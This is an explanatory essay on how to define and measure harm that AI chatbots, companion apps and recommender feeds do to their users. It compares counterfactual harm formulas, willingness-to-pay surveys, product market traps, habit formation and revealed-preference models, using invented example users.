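# How to define and measure the harm AI systems do to their users: consumption, preference satisfaction and capabilities

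## What a measure of harm has to specify

People use AI systems such as chatbots and assistants, companion apps that play the part of a friend or partner, and recommender feeds that pick the next video or post. These systems can please their users and hold them for hours a day, yet still leave them worse off. Finding out whether a system has done so requires both evidence and a definition of "worse off", and the people who study and regulate these systems do not agree on the definition. This section covers harm to users, the people who interact with a system themselves. Harm to third parties, such as the victim of a scam that someone wrote with a chatbot, raises separate questions.

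The lack of an agreed meaning matters for regulation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's proposal for an AI act, and they note that stakeholders had told the Commission it was important to define the term. Philosophers haven't settled on a definition either. The paper quotes the philosopher Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved notions.

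### Four choices

Anyone who claims that a system harmed a user has made four choices, whether or not they state them. The first is a welfare measure, which defines what makes a person better or worse off. The second is a baseline to compare the user's actual situation with. The obvious baseline is life without the system, but there are others. The third is a threshold for how much worse off a user must be to warrant action. If a product makes its users lose an hour's sleep once a year, it leaves them slightly worse off, but nobody would ban it for that. The fourth is who decides these matters, which could be the user, the company, a regulator or a court.

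Most of the dispute concerns the welfare measure. The main candidates are these:

- A consumption measure counts the goods and services a person consumes, valued at what the person would pay for them or accept to go without; a free chatbot enters the sum through consumer surplus, the value a person places on a good beyond its price.
- A preference measure counts how far people get what they want, which may mean what they choose, what they say they want, or what they would want with relevant information and time to reflect.
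- A capability measure counts what people are able to do and be: their functionings, such as being healthy or having friends, and their capabilities, the real opportunities to achieve these.
- Measures of subjective well-being count how people report feeling, or how satisfied they say they are with their lives.

Two invented users, Ana and Ben, will help test these measures. Each spends 14 hours a week with a free companion chatbot, rates it 9 out of 10 and would want $150 to give it up for a month. In this example, the chatbot has caused both to see friends monthly instead of weekly. Ben could resume his old habits at any time. Ana's friendships have lapsed, and she says she no longer misses them. Because their hours, ratings and price are identical, any judgment that the chatbot harms one more than the other has to be based on something else.

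### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Their formula gives the harm an action has caused once one knows how things turned out:

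$$h = \int_{y^*} \max\{0,\; u^* - u\} \; P_{\mathcal{M}}(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, such as giving someone access to a chatbot, and $\bar{a}$ is the default action it is compared with, such as giving no access. The context $x$ consists of facts about the situation that the action cannot change, and $y$ is the outcome that followed. $Y_{\bar{a}}$ is the outcome that would have followed the default action, and $y^*$ is one value it might have had. The causal model $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of equations for how outcomes depend on actions and chance. It is used to compute $P_{\mathcal{M}}$, the probability of $y^*$ given everything that actually happened. The user's utility function $U$ measures how well off the user is in each situation. Her actual utility is $u = U(a, x, y)$, and her utility under the default would have been $u^* = U(\bar{a}, x, y^*)$. The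 expression $\max\{0, \dots\}$ equals the difference in utility if the user would have been better off under the default, and zero otherwise. The integral adds up these losses, each weighted by its probability. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped.

As an invented example, suppose that a user's welfare with a chatbot is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the chatbot it would have been 0.7 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 with probability 0.4. The user loses 0.2 in the first case and gains 0.1 in the second. Expected harm is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, expected benefit is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the net loss is 0.08. Comparing averages gives the same net loss, since welfare without the chatbot averages 0.58. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

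The paper uses a medical example to explain why it separates harm from net loss. Half of all patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of them and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% either way, yet doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it, whereas in the paper's model 10% of all patients are killed by treatment 2 when they would have recovered on their own. Both treatments raise survival by 30 points, but treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10.

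A decision-maker who cares about this difference can subtract a penalty for harm, replacing $U$ with $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the degree of harm aversion. With $\lambda = 1$, the chatbot in the invented example scores 0.20 below the default instead of 0.08. Richens and colleagues applied this penalty to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from randomised trials, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. There is a further reason to keep the two apart if the probabilities are read as shares of a user population, because the 0.1 gained by each of forty users in a hundred does not help the sixty who lose 0.2 each.

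*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) objects that where the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight will in general let more people die than one that maximises survival. For example, an invented third treatment that cures 82% of patients and kills 18% saves two more in a hundred than treatment 1. But if half of those it kills would have recovered untreated, its harm is 9%, and a rule with $\lambda = 1$ rejects it. Whether that is right depends on how much worse one thinks it is to die of the treatment than of the disease. The extra weight is easier to defend for a leisure product, because people seldom die when it is withheld.

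The formula covers only outcomes. It leaves out process harm, the wrong a system may do to people by the way it influences them, whatever the outcome.

### A default level of welfare

Whether an action counts as harm depends heavily on the default action it is compared with. A man who considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs and then keeps them leaves the friend worse off than if he had given them, but few people would call that harm. Richens and colleagues account for this by treating keeping the clubs as the default. If the man is a shop assistant and the friend has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them is harm.

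Beckers and colleagues instead base the norm on a default utility $d$, a level of welfare below which harm begins. An action harms a person if the person's resulting utility is below $d$ and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Their example is a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters live partly on tips, the default is the waiter's welfare with the tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the diner does not harm the waiter, although the causal facts and the utilities are the same.

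*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) extended the definition to amounts of harm. The harm relative to an alternative is $\max(0, \min(d, u') - u)$, where $u$ is the actual utility, $u'$ is the utility under the alternative, and $d$ is the utility a person can fairly expect. If there are several alternatives, the largest such figure counts. For the invented chatbot user, we can average over the two possibilities, though Beckers, Chockler and Halpern treat this step with caution. If $d$ is 0.7 or more, expected harm is 0.12, as before. If $d$ is 0.6, expected harm falls to 0.06, because only the shortfall from 0.6 counts. If $d$ is 0.5, there is no harm, because the user already has what a person can fairly expect and the chatbot has only failed to provide more.

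The two approaches can give different measures of harm even when the facts are plain. For the two treatments above, Beckers and colleagues put harm at 16% of patients under treatment 1 and 20% under treatment 2, while Richens and colleagues put it at 0% and 10%. One reason is that Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once, so a death under treatment 1 can count as harm if treatment 2 would have saved the patient.

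There is no settled view of what a user can fairly expect of a companion app. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) uses two baselines, a world without the companion and a world in which its makers designed it more responsibly, and counts users as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would be in either. The second baseline is much more demanding. A companion that slightly eases someone's loneliness but jealously discourages them from seeing other people may leave them better off than having no companion would, but worse off than a better-designed one would. The paper also doesn't count a mere failure to benefit as harm, and it is not obvious how to keep that exclusion when the standard is a better product. Makers and critics will probably disagree in the way Beckers and colleagues describe for a self-driving car that injures its driver by steering into a barrier to avoid a worse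 crash. The manufacturer compares the two things the car could do and concludes that the injury was justified. The driver considers a third option, an alert that would have let him steer clear himself, and concludes that the car harmed him without justification.

Harm is also hard to measure when something else would have done the same damage. If one companion app had never existed, its users might have spent the same hours with a competitor's. A plain comparison with the default then shows no harm. By the same reasoning, a thief does not harm his victim if a second thief was ready to rob him a moment later. Beckers and colleagues and Richens and colleagues both reject that conclusion, and both avoid it by holding part of the situation fixed. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets one remove the first thief while keeping the second as inactive as he actually was. Richens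 and colleagues measure harm only along selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that a free choice of paths lets the modeller tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with cases where their rivals' definition counts too much as harm, such as an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier whom enemy snipers would have shot anyway. Neither group has a rule that removes the modeller's judgement.

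### How many lose, and how much

A threshold of seriousness can apply to the number of people who lose or to the size of their losses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines a measure for each. The harm rate is the share of people who do worse than they would under a reference action, and the harm value is the expected size of the loss. In the chatbot example, the harm rate is 0.6 and the harm value is 0.12. The paper's own example has four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases the patient does worse than on medication. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter.

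The draft European act refers to both the severity and the probability of harm but does not specify how to weigh one against the other. The distribution of harm across people also matters. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, and note that we judge them differently if, under one policy, the 1,000 all belong to one poor minority. A measure also has to specify when harm is serious enough to act on, because a default utility only marks where harm begins.

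Counting the people who are made worse off, without weighing how much each of them loses, leads to a stranger result. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes a hypothetical case with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis and six outcomes, which can be ranked uncontroversially from worst to best: death (1), tuberculosis resistant to strong antibiotics (2), tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), latent tuberculosis (4), cure with side effects (5) and cure without them (6). The table gives the results of each option and its expected utility on three scales, all of which rank the outcomes in that order.

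| Option | Outcomes | Utility = rank (1 to 6) | Utilities 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | Utilities 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die; 5/6 stay latent | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 resistant to strong drugs; 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 resistant to weak drugs; 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Suppose a doctor who wants to harm the fewest patients compares treatments in pairs, by the share of patients each switch would leave better off. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics helps between a half and two thirds of patients, so the doctor makes the switch. Moving from strong to weak antibiotics also helps between a half and two thirds, so the doctor switches again. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. The doctor's preferences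 are intransitive because a small improvement, such as a cure without nausea, counts as much as an escape from death.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer what they call interventionist harm, which counts a treatment as harmful if its expected utility across the population is lower than that of the standard treatment. In the chatbot example, the difference is the net loss of 0.08. This measure cannot rank treatments in a circle, because expected utilities are numbers, which have an order. The formula of Richens and colleagues also avoids circular rankings, because it weighs each loss by its size. The objection therefore applies more to harm rates than to counterfactual harm in general.

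A second advantage of the expected-utility approach is that it needs only average outcomes, which a randomised trial can measure. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, so a trial shows the net loss but not which individuals would have done better in the other group. For treatment 2 above, the survival figures alone (50% untreated, 80% treated) are compatible with any harm between 0% and 20%; the figure of 10% comes from an assumption about who would have recovered. Similarly, a trial of a companion app could establish the net loss of 0.08, but splitting it into 0.12 of harm and 0.04 of benefit usually takes further assumptions that no trial can test. However, the average conceals the people who end up worse off. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the practical gap is small, because people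 who accept counterfactual definitions and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. It is doubtful that a companion chatbot is such a setting.

### Where the utilities come from

The last two columns of the table rank the three options in opposite orders. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order from worst to best and differ only in how far apart they place them. Sawant and Stensrud point out that for any ranking of the three options, some scale will produce it, and they leave the choice of scale to others.

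The rest of this literature does the same. Richens and colleagues treat the utility function and the default action as inputs that the practitioner supplies; in the aripiprazole study, they set utility equal to the reduction in symptoms. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, reuse the harm formula with a utility that is either 0 or 1, and assume that experiments record it. Li and colleagues start from a numerical outcome where higher is better. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* concedes that specifying utility functions "remains highly subjective". Beckers and colleagues are the most explicit. They say that justifying a claim of harm requires justifying both the utility function and the default, and that the utility need not be the affected person's own. They suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one may want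 to use the parent's utility.

This gap is tolerable in medicine, because most people agree that cure is better than resistant disease and that death is worst. There is no such agreement on how to rank the outcomes for Ana and Ben. If the default is life without the chatbot, in which both would still see friends every week, only $U$ remains to be specified in the formula. If $U$ is the value they put on what they consume, the chatbot may well count as an equal gain for both. If $U$ is the satisfaction of their current preferences, Ana's lost friendships may not count as a harm at all, since she no longer wants them back. If $U$ measures real opportunities, she has lost something that Ben still has.

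## Consumption and willingness to pay

Economists measure consumption by the monetary value of goods and services, while platforms measure it by minutes watched, messages sent and the number of people who come back each day. An economist would count Ana and Ben's $150 as consumption, and a platform would count their 14 hours a week.

Consumption and willingness to pay can move in opposite directions. *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage* (Timko and Adena, 2026) reports a field experiment with different versions of an app. Behavioural design, meaning features that push people to engage more, doubled the time people spent in the app. When users could adjust these features, they spent less time in the app and were willing to pay more for it.

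Users also give up time. Ana and Ben each spend about 61 hours a month with the chatbot, so their $150 comes to roughly $2.50 an hour. An assistant that solved a problem in five minutes instead of twenty would be used for a quarter of the time and would probably be more valuable. Rising hours are therefore not evidence of either benefit or harm to users.

### The case for money

A regulator who has to compare a companion app with a homework tutor or a route planner can use money as a common unit. Hours and ratings help little, because an hour of navigation is not worth the same as an hour of conversation. *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, tracks the value of AI tools to Americans. Researchers ask people how much money they would accept to go without AI chatbots for a month, and they value everyday products in the same way. When the answers are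 in dollars, a regulator can weigh a gain from one product against a loss from another, and a court can order compensation.

Measuring willingness to pay also doesn't require an official view of what makes a good life. A housebound man may value a companion chatbot more than the weekly lunch club a regulator would prefer for him. The amount he would pay reflects knowledge of his daily life that the regulator lacks.

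Finally, consumer surplus counts the value of free services. Gross domestic product (GDP) values output at its price, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it, while a car accident can raise it through the repair bill. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes a newspaper article in which the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate Americans' surplus from generative AI at about $97 billion in 2024. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together had roughly $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI that year.

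### How a yes or no becomes a dollar figure

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate. It measures willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which someone would give up a product. This is the usual measure for things people already have. Willingness to accept equals consumer surplus because someone who gives up a product also stops paying for it. A subscriber who values a month of a chatbot at $170 and pays $20 would save that $20 by quitting, so she would accept $150, which is her surplus. For a free product, the surplus is the whole value.

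The estimate took five steps:

1. The researchers surveyed US adults online in July 2025 and March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They kept only people who had used generative AI, 1,491 in the earlier survey and 1,908 in the later one.
2. Each person saw a single offer, drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and said whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return.
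3. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. The probability that someone accepts an offer of $p$ dollars is $\Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)$, where $\Lambda$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the survey data determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
4. From the curve they read off the median, the price at which half would accept, and computed the mean.
5. They multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months.

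The mean is the area under the curve of people who would keep access:

$$\overline{\text{WTA}} = \int_0^{500} \left[\,1 - \Lambda(\alpha + \beta \ln p)\,\right] dp$$

Each extra dollar on the price scale adds to the sum the share of users who would still refuse at that price. The sum stops at $500, the highest offer.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
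| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

The last row multiplies the monthly value per user by the number of users and by 12 months, which is $98.00 × 98.78 million × 12 for 2025 and $124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 for 2026. The user numbers combine census figures with another research group's estimates that 48% and later 56% of adults used these tools. The medians are less precise than they look, since the paper's text also gives $2.27 for 2025 and $11.40 for 2026. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

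The mean valuation in the table is far higher than the median. In March 2026, half of all users would have given up every chatbot for a month for about the price of lunch. If everyone valued access at the median, the yearly total would be $15.9 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure. The rest of that figure comes from a minority who value access very highly, including the 12% who refused $500.

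This makes the total sensitive to the cap. The published mean and median imply a slope $\beta$ of about 0.41. At that slope, a cap of $200 would lower the mean to about $65, and a cap of $1,000 would raise it to about $200. For any slope below 1, the area grows without limit as the cap rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably call their cap conservative, but the rise between the two surveys is firmer evidence than the level of the estimate, because the method stayed the same.

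The offers were also hypothetical, so nobody gave anything up. The answers still follow a sensible pattern. Regular users' median valuations were $36.90 higher than infrequent users'. People who used AI for chitchat, relationships, reflection or role play were about four percentage points less likely to accept an offer than otherwise similar users, although this result is only marginally significant.

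Actual payments look much smaller. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used credit and debit card data for 174 million US consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for at least one major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. A subscription buys only what the paid version adds to the free one, so this doesn't refute the survey. Egan and colleagues also found that consumers care much less about which provider they use than about having AI at all. The $124.50 is therefore the value of all chatbots together, and someone who lost one chatbot but could switch to another would lose much less.

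### How harm would show up

On this measure, a change to a product harms its users if it lowers their surplus. Suppose a company deleted an AI companion's memory of past conversations, and the amount Ben would accept to give up the companion for a month fell from $150 to $90. He would have lost $60 a month and could claim that amount in compensation. A product's existence harms its users if their surplus is negative, meaning they would pay to be without it.

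Negative surplus is hard to find by studying users one at a time, because closing a chatbot account is free and nobody needs to pay to leave. The survey method cannot find it for any product, because the offers start at $1 and it measures surplus as the area under a curve of refusals, which cannot fall below zero.

Ana and Ben each gain $150 a month, about $25 more than the average user of AI chatbots. If we use these figures as the utilities in the counterfactual formula, the harm to each is zero and the benefit to each is $150. A defender of the measure would add that the $150 is already a net figure, because if Ben missed his weekly evenings with friends more than he enjoyed the chatbot, he would ask for less money to give it up, or quit.

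However, the $150 is the difference in value between next month with the chatbot and next month after quitting, not between next month with the chatbot and a month in which they had never used it. Suppose a month was worth $500 to each of them before they started using the chatbot. A month with it is worth $650 to Ben, and a month after quitting would be worth $500 again because he can resume his old habits. A month with it is worth $450 to Ana, and a month after quitting would be worth only $300 because her friendships have lapsed. Both would ask $150 to quit, but Ben is $150 better off than if he had never started, and Ana is $50 worse off.

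An economist can accept this example and still measure harm in money, because the error is in the baseline. With the right baseline, Ana's harm is $50. It is less clear how anyone would obtain that figure. Ana says she no longer misses her friends, so if a researcher asked her today what her old life was worth, she might well say less than $500.

### Product market traps

Other people's use of a product can also make life without it worse. Someone who leaves a platform while all their friends stay may miss invitations and jokes that would have reached them another way if the platform didn't exist. A user who stays then spends time or money partly to avoid a loss that the product created.

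In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied US college students who used TikTok and Instagram, which show posts through recommender feeds. In 2023, they asked the students the least they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A series of yes-or-no offers narrowed each student's price to a $20 range. A computer would then generate an offer. A selected student whose price was below that offer would be paid the full amount to deactivate, and one whose price was above it would keep the account and get nothing. Under this rule, people do best by stating their true price.

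The students put a price on quitting in three situations. In the first, they quit alone while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers had also offered money to quit to all other participating students at their university. In the third, they decided for all participants, including themselves, and could either ask to be paid for shutting everyone's accounts or give up money to have it done.

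| Average value of four weeks' access, active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| If the student quits alone | $55 | $47 |
| If the other participants are also offered money to quit | $39 | $37 |
| If all participants quit together | −$24 | −$6 |
| Share who would pay for all to quit | 60% | 46% |

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that the same students who wanted $55 to leave TikTok by themselves would on average have paid $24 for everyone to leave. Including students who don't use TikTok raises that average to $43.

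Bursztyn and colleagues explain the change of sign with two definitions of surplus. Let $u(1, X)$ be a person's utility from using the product when a share $X$ of other people use it, let $u(0, X)$ be the utility of not using it, and let $p$ be the price:

$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1, X) - p - u(0, X)$$

$$\text{product market surplus} = u(1, X) - p - u(0, 0)$$

The usual surveys measure individual surplus, which takes other people's use as given. Product market surplus compares the user's situation with a world in which nobody has the product, and the paper sets utility in that world, $u(0,0)$, to zero. A user is in a product market trap if individual surplus is positive and product market surplus is negative. Individual surplus minus product market surplus is the loss from being left out. The average TikTok user has an individual surplus of $55 and a product market surplus of −$24,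 so this loss is $79. Students who didn't use TikTok would pay $65 on average for others to stop, so they value the same loss at a similar amount.

Some of the gap might reflect dislike of technology companies or of seeing people on their phones. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with navigation apps, where non-users miss little. The value people placed on the apps fell when everyone else would quit too, but it stayed clearly positive. Students who wished a social platform didn't exist most often said they still used it because they feared missing out.

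The existence of the trap is more certain than its size. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused were probably happier with the product, since 39% of them would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two thirds of a university's students, which never happened, and students in the Instagram survey put the chance of it happening at about 45% on average. The answers also depend on how the question is asked, as 60% of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave TikTok for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it.

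Standard economics can accommodate this objection too, because an effect of one person's consumption on another is an externality, and product market surplus is still measured in dollars. But people's willing use of a product doesn't imply that they benefit from it, even if they are fully rational and have perfect self-control. A company can also raise its individual surplus figures without improving its product, because users demand more money to quit when non-users are made worse off.

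People find it hard to leave a trap one at a time, and it may not be enough for only some of them to leave. *Why Bans Fail*, a 2026 brief on Australia's social media ban, found that about one in four 14- and 15-year-olds complied, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. About two thirds would have had to comply before young teenagers thought complying was worthwhile.

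### Are there traps for AI chatbots?

In the closest test, which concerns schoolwork, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*) asked parents of teenagers the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. Parents gave a separate price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Their willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in other teenagers' use, so it was about $11, or more than 60%, higher in the 80% case than in the 20% case.

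The researchers also told half the parents about a field experiment in which students who had practised with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. These parents became more pessimistic about the effect of AI on their children's skills, but they were willing to pay about as much as before. They were more likely to favour a general ban, with 57% saying they would have preferred that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a press release on the study's journal publication, reports that around 20% of parents gave fear of their child falling behind as a reason.

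Further experiments found no significant change in how good parents thought the product was, or in their support for a ban, when they learned that more teenagers used AI. This suggests that parents were not simply taking other people's use as a sign of quality. The pattern looks like a trap, but it concerns parents who were buying for someone else in a competition for grades, and the researchers asked only whether parents would prefer a ban, not how much they would pay for one.

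No published study appears to have asked adult chatbot users what they would pay for everyone to quit. The effect may be weaker than for TikTok, because people don't meet their friends inside a companion chatbot, so someone without one isn't excluded from much. But at work, the pressure to keep up with colleagues could resemble the pressure on the parents.

Chatbots could also harm their users by drawing people away from the places they used before. Taitler and Ben-Porat, in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model users who choose between an AI system and a human forum such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The forum becomes more useful as more people use it, so each person who leaves for the AI system makes the forum a little worse for those who remain. Their main theorem is that users can end up worse off than if they had only the forum, even though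 the AI provider trains its system to maximise revenue. The title refers to a result about traffic, where a new road can slow every driver down. The theorem shows that this harm is possible but doesn't establish how common it is. The same reasoning could apply to Ana if her friends also took up companion chatbots, since fewer people would be free to see her.

### Income

What people would pay or accept also depends on how much money they have. Suppose Ana takes home $1,500 a month and Ben $15,000. If both name a price of $150, the chatbot probably matters more to Ana, because that is a tenth of her income and a hundredth of his. If they were equally attached to it, Ana would probably accept less than Ben because she needs the money more. A company that had to compensate both for the same loss would then owe her less.

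The evidence on how income affects the value people place on chatbots is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only a weak link between income and willingness to accept, which disappeared once they accounted for how people use the tools. But according to Egan and colleagues, people who earn over $200,000 a year are 1.7 times as likely to pay for an AI service as those who earn under $50,000. So income matters less to what people would accept than to what they buy. An analyst can also give extra weight to each dollar that goes to a poor person, but those weights come from a judgement about fairness, not from what anyone would pay.

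### Habits

People may also demand a high price to give something up because using it has become a habit. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) separates two parts of what people call addiction. A product is habit-forming if using it today increases the wish to use it tomorrow, and people have a self-control problem if they use it more than they wanted to beforehand. In the researchers' 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults and six major platforms, some participants were temporarily paid to use social media less. Their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests habit. Others could limit their own future screen time, and this substantially reduced their use, which suggests a lack of self-control.

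Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, conclude that addiction drives about a third of social media use. Participants in their study seemed to pay little attention to how habits form and to be only partly aware of their self-control problems. It is unknown whether the share is similar for chatbots. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research in which some people developed addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected their daily lives, and the chatbots' design may be part of the cause.

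Habit raises the price people ask for giving up an AI system. Someone who has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year will ask to be paid for the discomfort of stopping as well as for the lost pleasure. A question about giving it up for one month covers the period when that discomfort is worst. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people might want more than twelve times the monthly sum to give up AI for a year, but people with a strong habit could want less than twelve times, because the later months would be easier than the first. The paper lists "digital addiction" among the effects it leaves out.

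An economist might reply that the choices people make in advance are evidence too. If Ben would pay $10 a month for a limit that closes the chatbot at eleven each night, the late hours have negative value to him when he plans his day. But at eleven he might pay $10 to have the limit lifted. Both amounts measure his willingness to pay, and adding them up doesn't settle which one shows what is good for him.

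## Preference satisfaction: revealed, stated and informed

If welfare is measured by preference satisfaction, an AI system harms a user when her preferences end up less satisfied than they would have been under the baseline. The amount she will pay for something is one sign of how much she wants it, but she can also want things that nobody sells, such as honest answers or a novel she wrote without help. Anyone using this measure also has to decide which preference counts when a user's preferences conflict, as when Ben wants a limit that closes the chatbot at eleven and then, at eleven, wants to lift it.

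People usually know more about their own lives than a regulator does, as in the case of the housebound man and his lunch club. They also have a stronger motive to get the answer right, because they live with the result. Even when a user gets it wrong, overruling her wishes about her own evenings treats a competent adult like a child.

Preferences can also give a reason for placing outcomes a certain distance apart, which the harm formulas lacked. Suppose a user most prefers her old life with weekly evenings out, then life with a chatbot and monthly evenings out, then life with neither. Call the best 1 and the worst 0. To place the middle option, we ask what chance of the best, with the worst otherwise, she would find exactly as good as having the middle option for certain. If she says 70%, the middle option has a utility of 0.7, and moving her there from her old life does 0.3 of harm. John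 von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that this works for anyone whose preferences obey four axioms, including completeness, which requires that she can rank any two options. However, the method doesn't show that her 0.3 is as bad as another user's 0.3.

### Welfare itself, or evidence of it

Some defenders of preference satisfaction as a measure believe that being well off consists in getting what you want. Others believe only that what people want is good evidence of what is good for them.

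The stronger claim has trouble with preferences that don't concern a person's own life. Suppose Ben wants the library in his home town to stay open, and it does, but he moved away years ago and never hears about it. His preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe his life has gone better. A father who gives up his evening to help with homework also does what he most wants, though he may be worse off for it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, therefore separate welfare preferences, which concern a person's own welfare, from preferences about what is best overall, and separate both from elicited preferences, which are whatever a particular method collects. They argue that elicited preferences are typically "simply information as to what we truly care about". They make this point about training AI systems on many people's answers, but it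 also applies to a single user.

If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, finding that a fully informed Ben would still choose the chatbot settles whether it harms him. But if preferences are evidence of welfare, a regulator can weigh that finding against other evidence, such as Ben's sleep, and ask how well he judges his own interests. A commuter who has tried two route planners and feels no urge to use either is a better judge of her own interests than someone deciding at one in the morning whether to watch another video.

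The argument from respect holds on either view, but it mainly concerns what others may do to a user. A regulator can conclude that an app harms someone and still leave her free to use it.

### Revealed preference and the bowl of chips

Recommender feeds mostly rely on revealed preference. When a user watches a video to the end, the platform infers that she wants more like it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host whose guest has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. The same inference would have been fine if the bowl had held salad.

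Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The user sees a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the deliberate self while she still wants more, and takes time she could otherwise spend on something worth $W$. After each item, she still wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her but still take up that time. She can leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. With probability $p$, an item does appeal to it, and she moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. They call $p$ the moreishness of the content.

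A session therefore has a part that the deliberate self wants, with an average length of $1/(1-q)$ items, and a part that she doesn't want, with an average length of $p/(1-p)$. Her expected benefit $\mathbb{E}[S]$ and the expected length of the session $\mathbb{E}[T]$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \max\left(\frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p},\; 0\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

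The maximum is there because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. If she expects it to leave her worse off, she stays away, and both quantities are zero.

In an invented example with $\bar{v} = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$, the platform makes its content steadily more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the deliberate self |
|---|---|---|
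| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

The platform's sessions are longest when the user gains nothing from them, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any starting values in this version of the model. If the platform makes its content any more moreish, she quits altogether. If it had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising $q$ to 0.95 with no moreishness, sessions would again last 20 items but her benefit would be 20, so we can't tell the two cases apart by session length.

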